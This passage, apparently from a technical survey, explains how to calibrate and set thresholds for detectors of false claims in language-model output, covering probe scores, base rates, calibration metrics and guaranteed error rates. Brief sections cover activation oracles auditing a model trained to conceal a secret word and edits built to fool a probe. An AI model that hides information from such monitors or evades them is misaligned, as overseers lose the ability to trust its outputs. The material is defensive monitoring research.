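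Artificial training examples can also change *L*. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested the correction on classifiers built from decision trees. The correction worked when the researchers balanced the data by discarding common cases, but not when they used SMOTE, which creates new rare cases by interpolating between existing ones.

Even if *L* stays the same, the correction works only if the probe's scores are accurate probabilities for the training mix. A probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred training examples will often be overconfident. If it gives 0.99 to claims that are false 90% of the time in a balanced test, the correction turns 0.99 into 50% when the right answer is 8%. Researchers therefore need to check the scores on balanced claims held out from training before applying the correction.

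The base rate where the probe is used may also be unknown. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data. They start with a guess at the base rate, use it to correct all the scores, and take the average corrected probability as the next guess, repeating this until the guess stops changing. They compared this procedure with an older method, which for two classes is the Rogan–Gladen correction with the classifier in place of the judge. On artificial data where 10% of cases were positive, their procedure estimated 14.7% and the older method estimated 18.1%.

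Both estimates were too high because the network's errors pulled them towards the 50% base rate of its training set. The experiments didn't test base rates below 10%, but an error of the same size would be far more harmful at a base rate of 1%. With an estimate of 5.7%, a balanced score of 0.9 would become a probability of 35% instead of 8%. A random sample with human labels is a safer way to estimate a base rate this low.

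### Fitting a correction to labelled claims

Evaluators can label some held-out claims and learn how often claims with a given score are false, instead of relying on a formula. The usual methods start from *s*, the log-odds of the probe's score, which for a linear probe is *w* · *h* + *b*.

Temperature scaling divides *s* by one number, *T*:

*p* = σ(*s*/*T*)

The evaluator tries different values of *T* and keeps the one with the lowest log loss, the penalty used to train the probe. A *T* above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5, which helps if the probe is overconfident. But temperature scaling can't correct for a shifted base rate, because its formula has no constant term. For every positive *T*, a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 and a score of 0.9 stays above 0.5, but at a base rate of 1% these scores should become 1% and 8%.

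Platt scaling adds the missing constant:

*p* = σ(*a* *s* + *c*)

This is a logistic regression with one input, *s*. The slope *a* corrects over- or underconfidence, and the constant *c* can adjust for a change in base rate if the labelled claims have the same mix as the claims in use. Setting *a* = 1 and *c* = −4.60 reproduces the correction from a balanced set to a base rate of 1%.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability:

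1. Sort the labelled claims by score and give each an initial estimate of 1 if it is false and 0 if it is true.
2. Wherever an estimate is higher than the one after it, merge the two and replace both with their average.
3. Repeat until the estimates never decrease, averaging whole groups where necessary.

If seven claims in order of rising score are true, true, false, true, true, false and false, the initial estimates of the probability that each is false are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Merging replaces the middle three with their average, ⅓, which gives 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1. Isotonic regression can also correct for the base rate, but here it assigns a probability of 100% based on only two labelled claims.

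These methods have no fixed minimum number of false claims, but standard errors give a rough guide. In the normal-score model with an AUC of 0.95, fitting *T* on 50 false and 50 true claims leaves 1/*T* uncertain by about 40% either way. After a base-rate correction, a score that should give a probability of 8% could give one from 4% to 18%. With 200 of each, the range is about 6% to 12%.

Platt scaling has to estimate the slope just as precisely, and the constant as well. In a random sample with 20 false claims among 2,000, uncertainty in the constant alone makes the odds uncertain by a factor of at least 1.5 in either direction. With 100 false claims among 10,000, the factor is about 1.2. Isotonic regression needs the most false claims because it estimates each step in its output separately. Five steps with 100 false claims each would require 500, although it can produce a rougher curve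 from fewer.

The number of false claims in the sample matters more than their share of it, as Allison (2012) points out in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*. He considers 20 events in 1,000 cases a problem but says 200 in 10,000 may be fine. King and Zeng show that logistic regression also underestimates the probability of rare events in small samples. By their approximation for a simple case, the estimated odds are about 2% too low with 20 events in 2,000 cases and 22% too low with 2 events in 200. With 20 false claims, this bias is much smaller than the random error.

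Evaluators can label fewer claims by estimating the slope and the constant from different data. A balanced set, which may include planted false claims, can supply the slope, and an estimate of the base rate from a random sample can supply the constant. *PROBE* (2026), a system for database queries that very few rows match, does something similar. It fits one slope to two samples but gives each sample its own constant, then adjusts the constant it will use to match a target number of positives. Planted false claims that are unusually easy to detect would make the slope too steep.

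### Calibration measures when false claims are rare

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts claims by stated probability into bins, often ten of equal width, and compares each bin's average stated probability with the share of its claims that are false. ECE is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of claims in each bin.

At a base rate of 1%, a detector that gives every claim a probability of 1% has an ECE of zero, but it can't separate false claims from true ones. Large errors on a few claims are also easy to overlook because they barely raise the ECE. Suppose a detector gives 100 of 10,000 claims a probability of 90%, only 50 of those 100 are false, and all its other probabilities are calibrated. The ECE is only 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, but the probabilities that readers will act on are 40 percentage points too high.

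The Brier score averages (*p* − *y*)² over all claims, where *y* is 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one. Lower is better. If all claims in a bin have the same stated probability, it splits exactly into three parts:

Brier = Σ_k *f_k*(*p_k* − *o_k*)² − Σ_k *f_k*(*o_k* − π)² + π(1 − π)

Here *f_k* is the share of claims in bin *k*, *p_k* is their stated probability, and *o_k* is the share of those claims that are false. The first term, reliability, measures miscalibration. The second, resolution, measures how far the detector separates claims into groups with different error rates. The last term depends only on the base rate.

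Suppose the detector in the ten-thousand-claim example reports only two probabilities that a claim is false, one for the claims it flags and one for the rest. If true and false claims were equally common, these probabilities would be 94.7% and 9.5%. After the base-rate correction, they are 15.4% and 0.1%.

| Detector | AUC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
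| Balanced probabilities | 0.925 | 0.135 | 0.0538 | 0.243 |
| Corrected probabilities | 0.925 | 0 | 0.0086 | 0.033 |

The uncorrected detector's Brier score is more than five times as bad as that of the useless constant detector. The decomposition shows that miscalibration is the cause, because the uncorrected detector's reliability term is 0.0452, while its resolution is 0.0013, the same as after correction. The constant detector's resolution is zero.

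The corrected detector's Brier score is only 13% lower than the constant detector's, while its log loss is 41% lower. The Brier score uses squared error, which differs little between probabilities of 0.1% and 1%, even though the odds differ by a factor of about ten. Log loss is more sensitive to this difference, but it becomes infinite if a single false claim is given zero probability of being false. Isotonic regression can produce such zeros, so evaluators usually have to set a minimum probability.

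Checking calibration among high scores is more useful for claims that readers will act on. If 100 claims are each given a 90% probability of being false and 50 of them are false, Wilson's interval for the true share is 40 to 60%, well below 90%. If 10 of only 20 such claims are false, the interval widens to 30 to 70%. Sampling extra claims with high scores makes this check more precise.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) shows how much calibration can vary between datasets. Its probes mostly underestimated how often a judge labelled conversations high-stakes, and calibration was particularly poor on two of the datasets. On one, the probable cause was too few examples per bin. On the other, the probes also ranked conversations poorly, so they had probably not learned what made those conversations high-stakes.

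### How confident is an activation oracle?

A verbalizer usually gives no probability with its text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested ways to add one. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In the test, the other model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it, and the oracle had to name the word. Combining 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the model with the secret and three questions for the oracle gave 6,000 samples for each pairing of method and oracle.

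They compared five sources of confidence:

- Forced choice calculates the oracle's probability for each of the 20 possible words and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.
- Answer probability is the probability that the oracle gave to the word it wrote.
- Agreement is the share of 20 sampled answers that match the most common one.
- Label scoring asks the oracle how confident it is and reads the probability it gives to the reply "very high".
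- Written confidence asks the oracle for a number from 0 to 100.

Each cell gives the ECE, then the AUC. Confidence here means the probability that an answer is correct, so the AUC is the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0.078 / 0.940 | 0.080 / 0.936 | 0.090 / 0.922 | 0.131 / 0.959 |
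| Answer probability | 0.255 / 0.840 | 0.131 / 0.835 | 0.037 / 0.666 | 0.151 / 0.905 |
| Agreement (default sampling) | 0.057 / 0.829 | 0.147 / 0.851 | 0.177 / 0.724 | 0.134 / 0.887 |
| Label scoring | 0.425 / 0.812 | 0.069 / 0.778 | 0.181 / 0.635 | 0.088 / 0.813 |
| Written confidence | 0.582 / 0.516 | 0.753 / 0.404 | 0.783 / 0.500 | 0.562 / 0.531 |

Forced choice had the best AUC on every oracle, though it did not have the lowest ECE on any of them. It was also correct more often, 53 to 65% of the time compared with 22 to 43% for the oracle's most likely free-text answer. On every oracle, at least 90% of the more confident half of its answers were correct.

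The explanation is that generic answers such as "secret", "password" or "yes" take probability away from the right word, even when the oracle gives that word much more probability than the other 19. Between 98 and 100% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words and were either generic or empty. Forced choice excludes these answers, and it found the secret word in 32 to 48% of the failed cases.

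The method depends on the right answer being in the list. Its probabilities always add up to 1, so if the right answer is missing, a wrong one may still get a high probability. An auditor could use the method to check which of five known instructions a model received, but not to find an unknown hidden goal.

Written confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher confidence on average when it was wrong. Platt scaling, fitted to a random half of the Qwen3.6-27B samples, still lowered the ECE of written confidence from 0.744 to 0.017 on the other half. It gave nearly every answer a probability close to the oracle's overall accuracy, much like the detector that always outputs 1%. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE only to 0.403, because it can't move a confidence from above 50% to below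 50%, and just 23% of the answers were correct.

A random split also makes calibration look easier than it is, because the same secret words occur in both halves. On Qwen3-8B, Platt scaling lowered the ECE of written confidence to 0.009 with a random split, but only to 0.219 when Torrielli and colleagues fitted it on ten words and tested it on the other ten. Accuracy on that oracle ranged from 12% for "rock" to 83% for "moon", so confidence fitted to the average accuracy on one set of words was wrong for another.

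If an auditor can't list the answers, agreement between samples is the most reliable option Torrielli and colleagues found, provided that the answers vary by the right amount. The sampling temperature, which is unrelated to the *T* in temperature scaling, controls this variation. They choose the temperature at which average agreement matches accuracy on a few labelled secret words. On Gemma-2-9B, the ECE was 0.177 at the default setting and 0.040 at the best one. On Gemma-3-27B, tuning with five labelled words helped much less, lowering the ECE from 0.135 to 0.124. Labelling even five words takes substantial work, because each needs 300 samples and its own specially trained model.

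With more labels, Platt scaling of the answer probability works about as well as agreement and needs one generated answer instead of 20. On random splits, the ECE of Platt scaling was between 0.018 and 0.030 on all four oracles.

These results all come from a task in which wrong answers are common. If only 1% of an oracle's answers were false, an ECE of 0.03 would be three times the base rate, and a method could get a lower ECE by giving every answer a 99% chance of being correct. Someone with neither a list of answers nor any labels cannot check calibration, but can still use answer probability and agreement to decide which answers to check, because both ranked correct answers above wrong ones at least 66% of the time on every oracle.

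## How should the threshold for flagging be chosen?

Even with calibrated scores, someone has to decide how high a score must be before the detector flags a claim. The threshold in the ten-thousand-claim example flagged 90 of the 100 false claims and 495 of the 9,900 true ones, but it was an arbitrary choice. If true and false claims have normally distributed scores with equal variance, those two figures are enough to work out what any other threshold would do. Four common rules give these results:

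| Rule | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Least cost, if a miss costs 20 times a false alarm | 82 | 220 | 27% |
| False-positive rate of 1% | 73 | 99 | 42% |
| Precision of at least 50% | 68 | 68 | 50% |
| 200 claims to check | 75 | 125 | 38% |

### Weighing misses against false alarms

Suppose a claim has a probability *p* of being false. On average, leaving it unflagged costs *p* times the cost of a miss, and flagging it costs 1 − *p* times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

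*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. With each false alarm counted as 1 and each miss as 20, the errors in the example total 580 at this threshold, compared with 695 at the original threshold and 2,000 if the detector flags nothing.

This rule suits an operator who can estimate how bad each kind of mistake is, and it allows different thresholds for different claims. If missing a wrong drug dose is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag any dose with more than a 0.5% chance of being wrong. The probabilities must be calibrated to the base rate of false claims where the detector is used. For a probe trained on balanced data and well calibrated on it, a raw score of 0.83 corresponds to a 4.8% chance that a claim is false when the base rate is 1%.

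Few people can say whether a miss is 5 or 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but in the example, a ratio of 5 leads to about 130 flags and a ratio of 50 leads to about 530. Showing the operator the results for several ratios is probably more useful than asking for one ratio.

### Limits on false alarms, precision or workload

A fixed false-positive rate is a good choice when the base rate is unknown or keeps changing. Evaluators can measure this rate on true claims alone, and they don't have to change the threshold when false claims become rarer, although precision still falls. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the example detector's precision is 42% when 1% of claims are false but only 7% when 0.1% are.

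If readers see the flags as warnings, or a program deletes flagged claims automatically, a minimum precision is more appropriate. The threshold needed to reach that precision rises as false claims become rarer. High precision can also mean missing most of the false claims. At 90% precision, the example detector would catch about 33 false claims and raise about 4 false alarms. Some detectors can't meet such a target at any threshold. For example, the precision of the invented detector B never gets above 16.8%.

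When people check every flag, the threshold may depend on how many claims they have time to check. If they can check 200, they should take the 200 with the highest scores, which requires neither labels nor calibration. For claims that arrive one at a time, the operator can set the threshold at the score that 2% of recent claims exceeded. The drawback of a fixed workload is that people check 200 claims whether the batch contains no false claims or 500.

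### Two common defaults

Many studies set the threshold at 0.5 or at the value that maximises Youden's *J*, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. Fiedler's *J* for judges is the same quantity. Aiersilan uses 0.5 for the probes and Youden's *J* for the other detectors, on data in which about half the answers are false.

Maximising J implies a particular ratio of costs. With *R* for recall, *F* for the false-positive rate and π for the base rate, choosing the threshold with the lowest expected cost means maximising

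π × *R* × cost of a miss − (1 − π) × *F* × cost of a false alarm

Let *R* be the share of false claims that are flagged, *F* the share of true claims that are flagged, and π the base rate of false claims. Choosing the threshold that maximises *J* = *R* − *F* amounts to treating a miss as (1 − π)/π times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio is 1 at a base rate of 50% and 99 at a base rate of 1%. In the example, the threshold that maximises *J* catches 93 false claims and flags 710 true ones, so precision is 12%. A ratio of 99 could be right for claims about drug doses, but an operator who uses *J* by default has probably not considered whether the ratio suits their application.

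The effect of a threshold of 0.5 depends on whether the scores have been corrected for the base rate. On the raw scores of a calibrated probe trained on balanced data, this threshold maximises J, and the detector flags 803 claims. After correction to a base rate of 1%, 0.5 is the right threshold if misses and false alarms are equally bad. The detector then flags 58 claims, 46 of which are false.

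### Choosing a threshold on the test data

An evaluator who picks the threshold on the test data will usually overstate the detector's performance. Suppose a test has 20 false claims and the evaluator lowers the threshold until the detector catches all of them. Measured recall is then 100%. At that threshold, the detector would catch about 95% of false claims on average in new data from the same source. In about one such test out of 20, the true recall would be below 86%.

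Aiersilan's results suggest that the thresholds for one comparison method, EigenScore, were tuned and tested on the same data. EigenScore measures how much a model's internal states vary over several sampled answers. Its AUC was below 0.5, which is worse than chance, on five of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but its accuracy was above 50% on all 12. Maximising J on the scores being tested would produce this pattern, because flagging everything gives a J of zero, so the best threshold can't do worse.

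The problem also affects false-positive rates. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, half of them negative. In each dataset they chose the lowest threshold with a measured false-positive rate of at most 5%. The true rate was above 5% for about half of these thresholds. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the rate over five parts of the data, did no better. Neither approach leaves a margin for sampling error.

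Dingeto checked for this kind of overstatement in the tests with planted false words on Pythia-160M. He set the threshold for 90% precision on one part of the data and measured recall on another. For the harder edits, recall was 87.8%, compared with 86% when he tuned the threshold on the evaluation data. For edits chosen to fool the probe by someone with full knowledge of it, recall was 73.2%, compared with 70%. So tuning on the evaluation data had not inflated the original results, which is plausible for a single threshold set on hundreds of claims. On the control model, no threshold reached 90% precision, even for random false words.

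Both parts of the data came from the same run, so the check provides little evidence about claims from elsewhere. The 90% precision also applies only to that test's mix of true and planted claims, which Dingeto doesn't report. If 1% of claims were false, a detector with 87.8% recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% to reach 90% precision.

### Guaranteeing a false-positive rate

Tong and colleagues offer a way to choose a threshold with the missing margin built in. It belongs to Neyman–Pearson classification, which limits one kind of error and then makes the other as small as possible. The operator picks a maximum false-positive rate α and a small probability δ of exceeding it. For claims, the procedure is:

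1. Set aside *n* true claims that played no part in training the probe.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank *k*, calculate the chance that a threshold at the *k*-th score has a false-positive rate above α. This is at most

   *v*(*k*) = Σ_(*j*=*k*)^*n* C(*n*, *j*) (1 − α)^*j* α^(*n*−*j*)

   where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* claims from *n*.
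4. Take the smallest *k* for which *v*(*k*) is at most δ, and flag claims that score above the *k*-th score.

The formula comes from comparing the *k*-th score with the ideal threshold, which a share α of all true claims exceed. The *k*-th score is too low only if at least *k* of the *n* scores fall below this threshold. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, so the probability that the *k*-th score is too low is a sum of binomial probabilities.

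Suppose an operator has 1,000 true claims and wants 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 1%. The rule gives *k* = 996, so four claims score above the threshold, a measured rate of 0.4%. Allowing ten claims above the threshold, a measured rate of 1%, would leave a 58% chance that the true rate is higher than 1%. The margin between 0.4% and 1% lowers the example detector's recall from 73% to about 64%. The margin shrinks with more data. With 10,000 true claims, the rule allows 83 above the threshold, a measured rate of 0.83%.

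There is also a minimum sample size. Even the highest score is safe only if (1 − α)^*n* is at most δ, which means that

*n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

This is the exact form of the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 5% takes at least 59 true claims with no false alarm. A limit of 1% takes 299, and 0.1% takes 2,995. At a base rate of 1%, a random sample of about 3,030 claims would contain 2,995 true ones. With only that many true claims, the threshold is the highest score among them, and the example detector would typically catch about 32% of false claims. A much larger sample could bring this close to 43%.

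The rule uses no false claims to set the threshold, so all of them are available for training. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) applies the rule to text classification and similarly trains on all of one class and part of the other, then uses the rest of that second class to set the threshold.

The usual limits on the false positive rate, α, are too lenient when false claims are rare. Tong and colleagues use a default of 5%, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use 10% in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*. If 1% of claims are false, a detector with perfect recall would have a precision of only 17% at the first rate and 9% at the second.

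Operators can also reverse the classes to guarantee a minimum recall. For 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%, they need 29 false claims held out from training, and the threshold must be low enough to catch all of them. In the example, this threshold would typically flag about 14% of true claims. Tong and colleagues used this version to predict state-led mass killings, which began in 60 of 6,365 records. They suggest a threshold that, with 90% confidence, would miss at most 20% of these killings, if political scientists can accept false alarms on up to 40% of other cases.

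### Guaranteeing precision

Precision is harder to guarantee because it doesn't always rise with the threshold. If a few true claims have the highest scores of all, raising the threshold can lower precision. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a method that works for error rates of this kind. One version goes as follows:

1. List the candidate thresholds in order, usually starting with the strictest, before looking at the calibration data (the labelled claims used to choose the threshold).
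2. For each threshold, calculate a p-value, the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly the limit α.
3. Go down the list and stop at the first p-value above δ.
4. Use any threshold that passed, usually the lowest, because it flags the most claims.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passed meets the limit. Because testing stops at the first failure, no correction for the number of thresholds tested is needed. The Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by that number, is much stricter. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and no false alarms, it would require 986 true claims instead of 299 to show a false-positive rate below 1%.

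For precision, the errors are the wrong flags. Angelopoulos and colleagues do the equivalent calculation for a classifier that can abstain, counting mistakes only among the cases it answers. If a threshold gives *m* flags and *w* of them are wrong, the p-value is the chance of getting at most *w* wrong flags out of *m* if each flag is wrong with probability α. In the example, the threshold with 68 correct flags and 68 wrong ones has a p-value of 0.53 for a precision of at least 50%, so it fails. A slightly higher threshold, with 62 correct flags and 43 wrong ones, has a p-value of about 0.04 and passes if all the higher thresholds passed.

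Very strict thresholds can't pass because they flag too few claims. Dingeto's 27 correct flags out of 27 in the artificial stories would narrowly fail to guarantee 90% precision, because 0.9²⁷ is 0.058, which is above 0.05. Even a detector that makes no false flags needs at least 29 flags to pass. A list that began with stricter thresholds would therefore fail at once, so the operator should start where the detector is likely to flag enough claims. In a test on image classification, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds at which the classifier answered fewer than 25 cases.

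The method can also impose two limits at once, such as a minimum precision and a minimum recall, by using the larger of the two p-values for each threshold. If no threshold passes, the method returns none. A more elaborate version of the method exceeded its limits in 10% of 1,000 random splits of an image dataset, the most that δ = 10% allows, so the guarantee need not be overly cautious.

### What the guarantees assume

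Both methods assume that the calibration claims are independent draws from the population on which the detector will run. Tong and colleagues list this as a limitation of their rule. Claims from the same explanation are usually not independent, so 2,995 claims from 150 explanations provide a weaker guarantee than the formula implies. Using one claim per explanation would restore independence but require 2,995 explanations.

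A guarantee on the false-positive rate still holds if only the base rate of false claims changes, but a guarantee on precision does not. The operator therefore needs to calibrate a precision threshold on a random sample of claims from actual use, or weight the calibration claims to match actual use.

The labels also have to be correct. If a judge misses 5% of false claims and the base rate is 1%, a set of 2,995 claims that it labels true will contain one or two false ones. The detector tends to give these high scores, and even one can raise the threshold and reduce recall, although the limit on false positives still holds. It is worse if the judge wrongly labels as false the same true claims that the detector scores highly, because those claims will be missing from the calibration set and the threshold will be too low.

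### From claims to whole explanations

False alarms add up over an explanation just as false claims do. With a false-positive rate of 1% per claim and 20 independent claims per explanation, the detector flags at least one claim in 18% of wholly true explanations. With 65 claims, it does so in 48%. For the detector to flag only 1% of wholly true 20-claim explanations, its false-positive rate per claim would have to be about 0.05%.

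An operator can avoid assuming that false alarms within an explanation are independent by applying the order-statistic rule to whole explanations, which only have to be independent of each other. The score of an explanation is then the highest score among its claims, and the calibration set consists of explanations without false claims. The set must contain at least 299 explanations to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a false-positive rate of at most 1% per explanation.

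Another option is to report the average number of false alarms per explanation, which doesn't depend on whether false alarms cluster. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports this average for long answers. Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, to correct its own false statements. One probe finds the entities in an answer and another estimates the probability that each is false. If the estimate is at least 0.7, the system prompts the model to keep, correct or withdraw the statement. They did not tune this threshold for the evaluation.

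The results below are the trained model's averages over three random seeds. In one setting, the system inserted corrections into the answer while the model was writing it, and in the other it only recorded them.

| | Corrections recorded only | Corrections inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Entities per answer | 63.4 | 59.1 |
| False entities per answer | 15.8 | 9.6 |
| False entities caught per answer | 9.6 | 5.4 |
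| False alarms per answer | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Precision | 88% | 85% |
| Recall | 61% | 56% |

When the system only recorded corrections, about 48 entities per answer were not false, so 1.3 false alarms per answer is a false-positive rate of about 2.6%. If false alarms were independent, 72% of answers would contain at least one. The precision is high because about a quarter of the entities were false. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be about 19% if only 1% of entities were false.

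False alarms are harmful in this system because the trained model changed or withdrew almost all of the true statements that the probe wrongly flagged. Before training, the model kept between 29 and 44% of such statements. When the probe was right and the system inserted the corrections, the trained model corrected or withdrew the false statement about 58% of the time.

These figures can be used to calculate a threshold by comparing the benefit and harm of flagging. Prasad and colleagues count a damaged true statement as one new false statement. A flag with probability *p* of being right then removes 0.58 × *p* false statements on average and adds 1 − *p*. The benefit exceeds the harm when *p* is above 0.63, so 0.7 is a sensible threshold if the probe is calibrated.

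A threshold of 0.7 would be too low if false entities were rare. About 23% of the entities in the probe's training data were false, so at a base rate of 1%, a score of 0.7 corresponds to about a 7% probability that the entity is false. If recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the system would fix about 0.2 false statements per answer and damage about 1.7 true ones. To flag only entities with more than a 63% probability of being false, the operator would have to raise the threshold to about 0.98.

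## Do test results carry over to other text and other models?

Guarantees about a detector's threshold apply only to claims like those used to set it, but operators often use the detector on a new subject, a new kind of claim or an updated model. How well it works there depends on what it learned in training, and a test set that mixes several kinds of text can hide this dependence.

### Mixed test sets

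Suppose a test set contains two tasks with 1,000 claims each. In the summaries, 1% of claims are false, and in the lists of citations, 30% are. A detector gives every citation claim a score of 0.8 and every summary claim a score of 0.2, so it recognises the task and nothing else. The pooled AUC compares all 310 false claims with all 1,690 true ones:

| False claim from | True claim from | Pairs | Share counted as correct |
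|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Summaries | 297,000 | 100% |
| Citations | Citations | 210,000 | 50% (ties) |
| Summaries | Summaries | 9,900 | 50% (ties) |
| Summaries | Citations | 7,000 | 0% |

The pooled AUC is 406,950/523,900, or about 0.78, although the AUC within each task is exactly 0.5. The pooled figure is high because 58% of the pairs compare claims from different tasks. Knowing that citations are riskier than summaries is useful, but the operator already knows which task each claim comes from. To test whether the detector adds anything beyond that, evaluators have to calculate AUC separately for each task.

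*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) shows this effect in published results on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied material. Its three tasks are answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into prose (data-to-text). Annotators found false content in 86% of Llama 2 7B's data-to-text answers, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

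The researchers re-examined two detectors. ReDeEP measures how much a model attends to the supplied text and how much its learned knowledge changes its predictions, while SAPLMA is a classifier trained on activations. They compared both with a plain logistic regression on activations and with a rule that flags every data-to-text answer. These are the AUCs for Llama 2 7B:

| Detector | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries | Pooled |
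|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| SAPLMA | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Flag all data-to-text answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

All three detectors have a higher AUC on the pooled data than on any single task. The rule that looks only at the task comes within 0.02 of ReDeEP's AUC. A probe could easily learn the same rule, because the JSON in data-to-text prompts is distinctive. A linear probe on the model's last layer identified those prompts perfectly.

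ReDeEP's score of 0.40 on data-to-text answers doesn't show that it is worse than chance. The published precision and recall imply that only 27 of these answers had no false content, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.52. The logistic regression seems to do better than chance within each task, though by much less than its pooled 0.80 suggests.

That signal did not carry over to another dataset. When Dubanowska and colleagues moved detectors from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the overall AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. They had chosen the layers and settings that worked best on the pooled RAGTruth data. This may have favoured layers that reveal the task, so other layers might have transferred better.

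Pooling subjects can also make a detector look worse than it is. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues tested a measure of how spread out an answer's activations are in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2025). For large errors, its AUC was 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on historical dates and 0.53 on counting words, but only 0.57 on all three together. The measure differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so no single threshold suited all three subjects.

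To fix this, they compared each answer with altered copies of itself. They changed the number by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction, recalculated the statistic, and measured how far the original's value was from the copies' average. This raised the pooled AUC for small errors from 0.56 to 0.96. They tested only template answers with one number each, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a name or a reason, where the evaluator would have to invent plausible alternatives.

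### What a text-only baseline can show

A probe may also respond to the wording of false claims. Hussain and Kantarcioglu checked for this in their comparison of 22 detectors. In four of their six collections, the prompt contained both a correct and a false answer. Their text-only baseline compares the words of the false answer with those of the reference answer, without using activations. Its AUC was 0.98 on HaluEval (general questions), 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

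For AUCs above 0.85, they describe three checks:

1. They resample the test items 1,000 times to get a 95% interval, whose lower limit must be above 0.80.
2. They shuffle the labels 30 times and recalculate the AUC, which should average about 0.5.
3. They subtract the text-only baseline's AUC, and the difference must be more than 0.05.

They list eight results. The three that passed were all on HaluBench, a collection of freely written answers labelled by an automated judge. The AUCs were 0.915 for DRIFT, their linear probe on how activations change between layers; 0.966 for a probe that compares activations before and after the answer; and 0.956 for a combination of methods that includes both probes.

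The count of three out of eight is unreliable. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state elsewhere that the before-and-after probe works only when the prompt contains the answer, which makes two of the three successes doubtful. The list omits several other AUCs above 0.85, including SAPLMA's 0.911 on HaluBench, which beats the baseline by almost as much as DRIFT. DRIFT's AUC on the medical questions is also 0.890 in the list but 0.55 in the main results.

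A direct test on HaluEval is more convincing. DRIFT had an AUC of 0.96 when the prompt supplied the answers, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own. A probe's score on supplied answers can therefore be a very poor guide to how well it checks a model's own explanations.

A high AUC for a text-only baseline shows that a detector could pass the test without reading activations, but not that a particular probe did so. The activations might also contain a signal of truth that the test can't separate from wording. To find out, evaluators can test the probe on true and false claims with closely matched wording, or check whether adding the probe's score improves a text classifier.

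This baseline also needs the reference answer, which no detector has in actual use. Its score of 0.98 shows that right and wrong answers use different words, as expected. A classifier trained on answers without access to the reference would be a fairer comparison.

A low AUC for the baseline is also only weak evidence that there are no shortcuts. In RAGTruth the shortcut was the data format in the prompt, which a baseline that compares only answers would miss. Evaluators therefore need a separate baseline for each shortcut they suspect, such as task, length or the obscurity of the person described.

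### Words outside the training list

RECAP, which trains a model to keep chosen content readable, has a similarly narrow effect. It gave the probe no advantage on words outside the training list (an AUC of 0.66, against 0.70 for the control). In all eight of Dingeto's training runs with RECAP on Pythia-160M, these words were no easier to read than in the control model.

The chosen words also became harder to read within a few hundred steps when Dingeto removed the extra classifiers and continued to fine-tune the model. A developer who updates such a model has to keep using the extra training or repeat it at intervals, which takes about a tenth of the computation. A test of the original model therefore does not show that the same content is still readable in a fine-tuned version.

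### Probes on an updated model

An old probe may stop working even if the content remains readable. The two-number probe from the earlier example, with weights (1.5, 0.5) and constant −1, gave the activation (2, −1) a score of 0.82. If further training rotates all activations by a quarter turn, so that the same claim now has the activation (−1, −2), the probe's score falls to 0.03, although the activation contains the same information.

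Dingeto observed this kind of drift in models that were still in training. Probes fitted at one point fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. The repair is a map from the new activations back to the old ones:

1. Run the same texts through the old and new versions of the model, and save both sets of activations.
2. Find the matrix *A* and vector *c* that make *A* *h*_new + *c* as close as possible to *h*_old.
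3. Apply the map to each new activation, then use the old probe unchanged.

None of these steps requires labeling claims. The map restored the probes' performance in all nine cases Dingeto tested. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so training had also stretched or skewed the activations. The map can't recover information that the model no longer stores.

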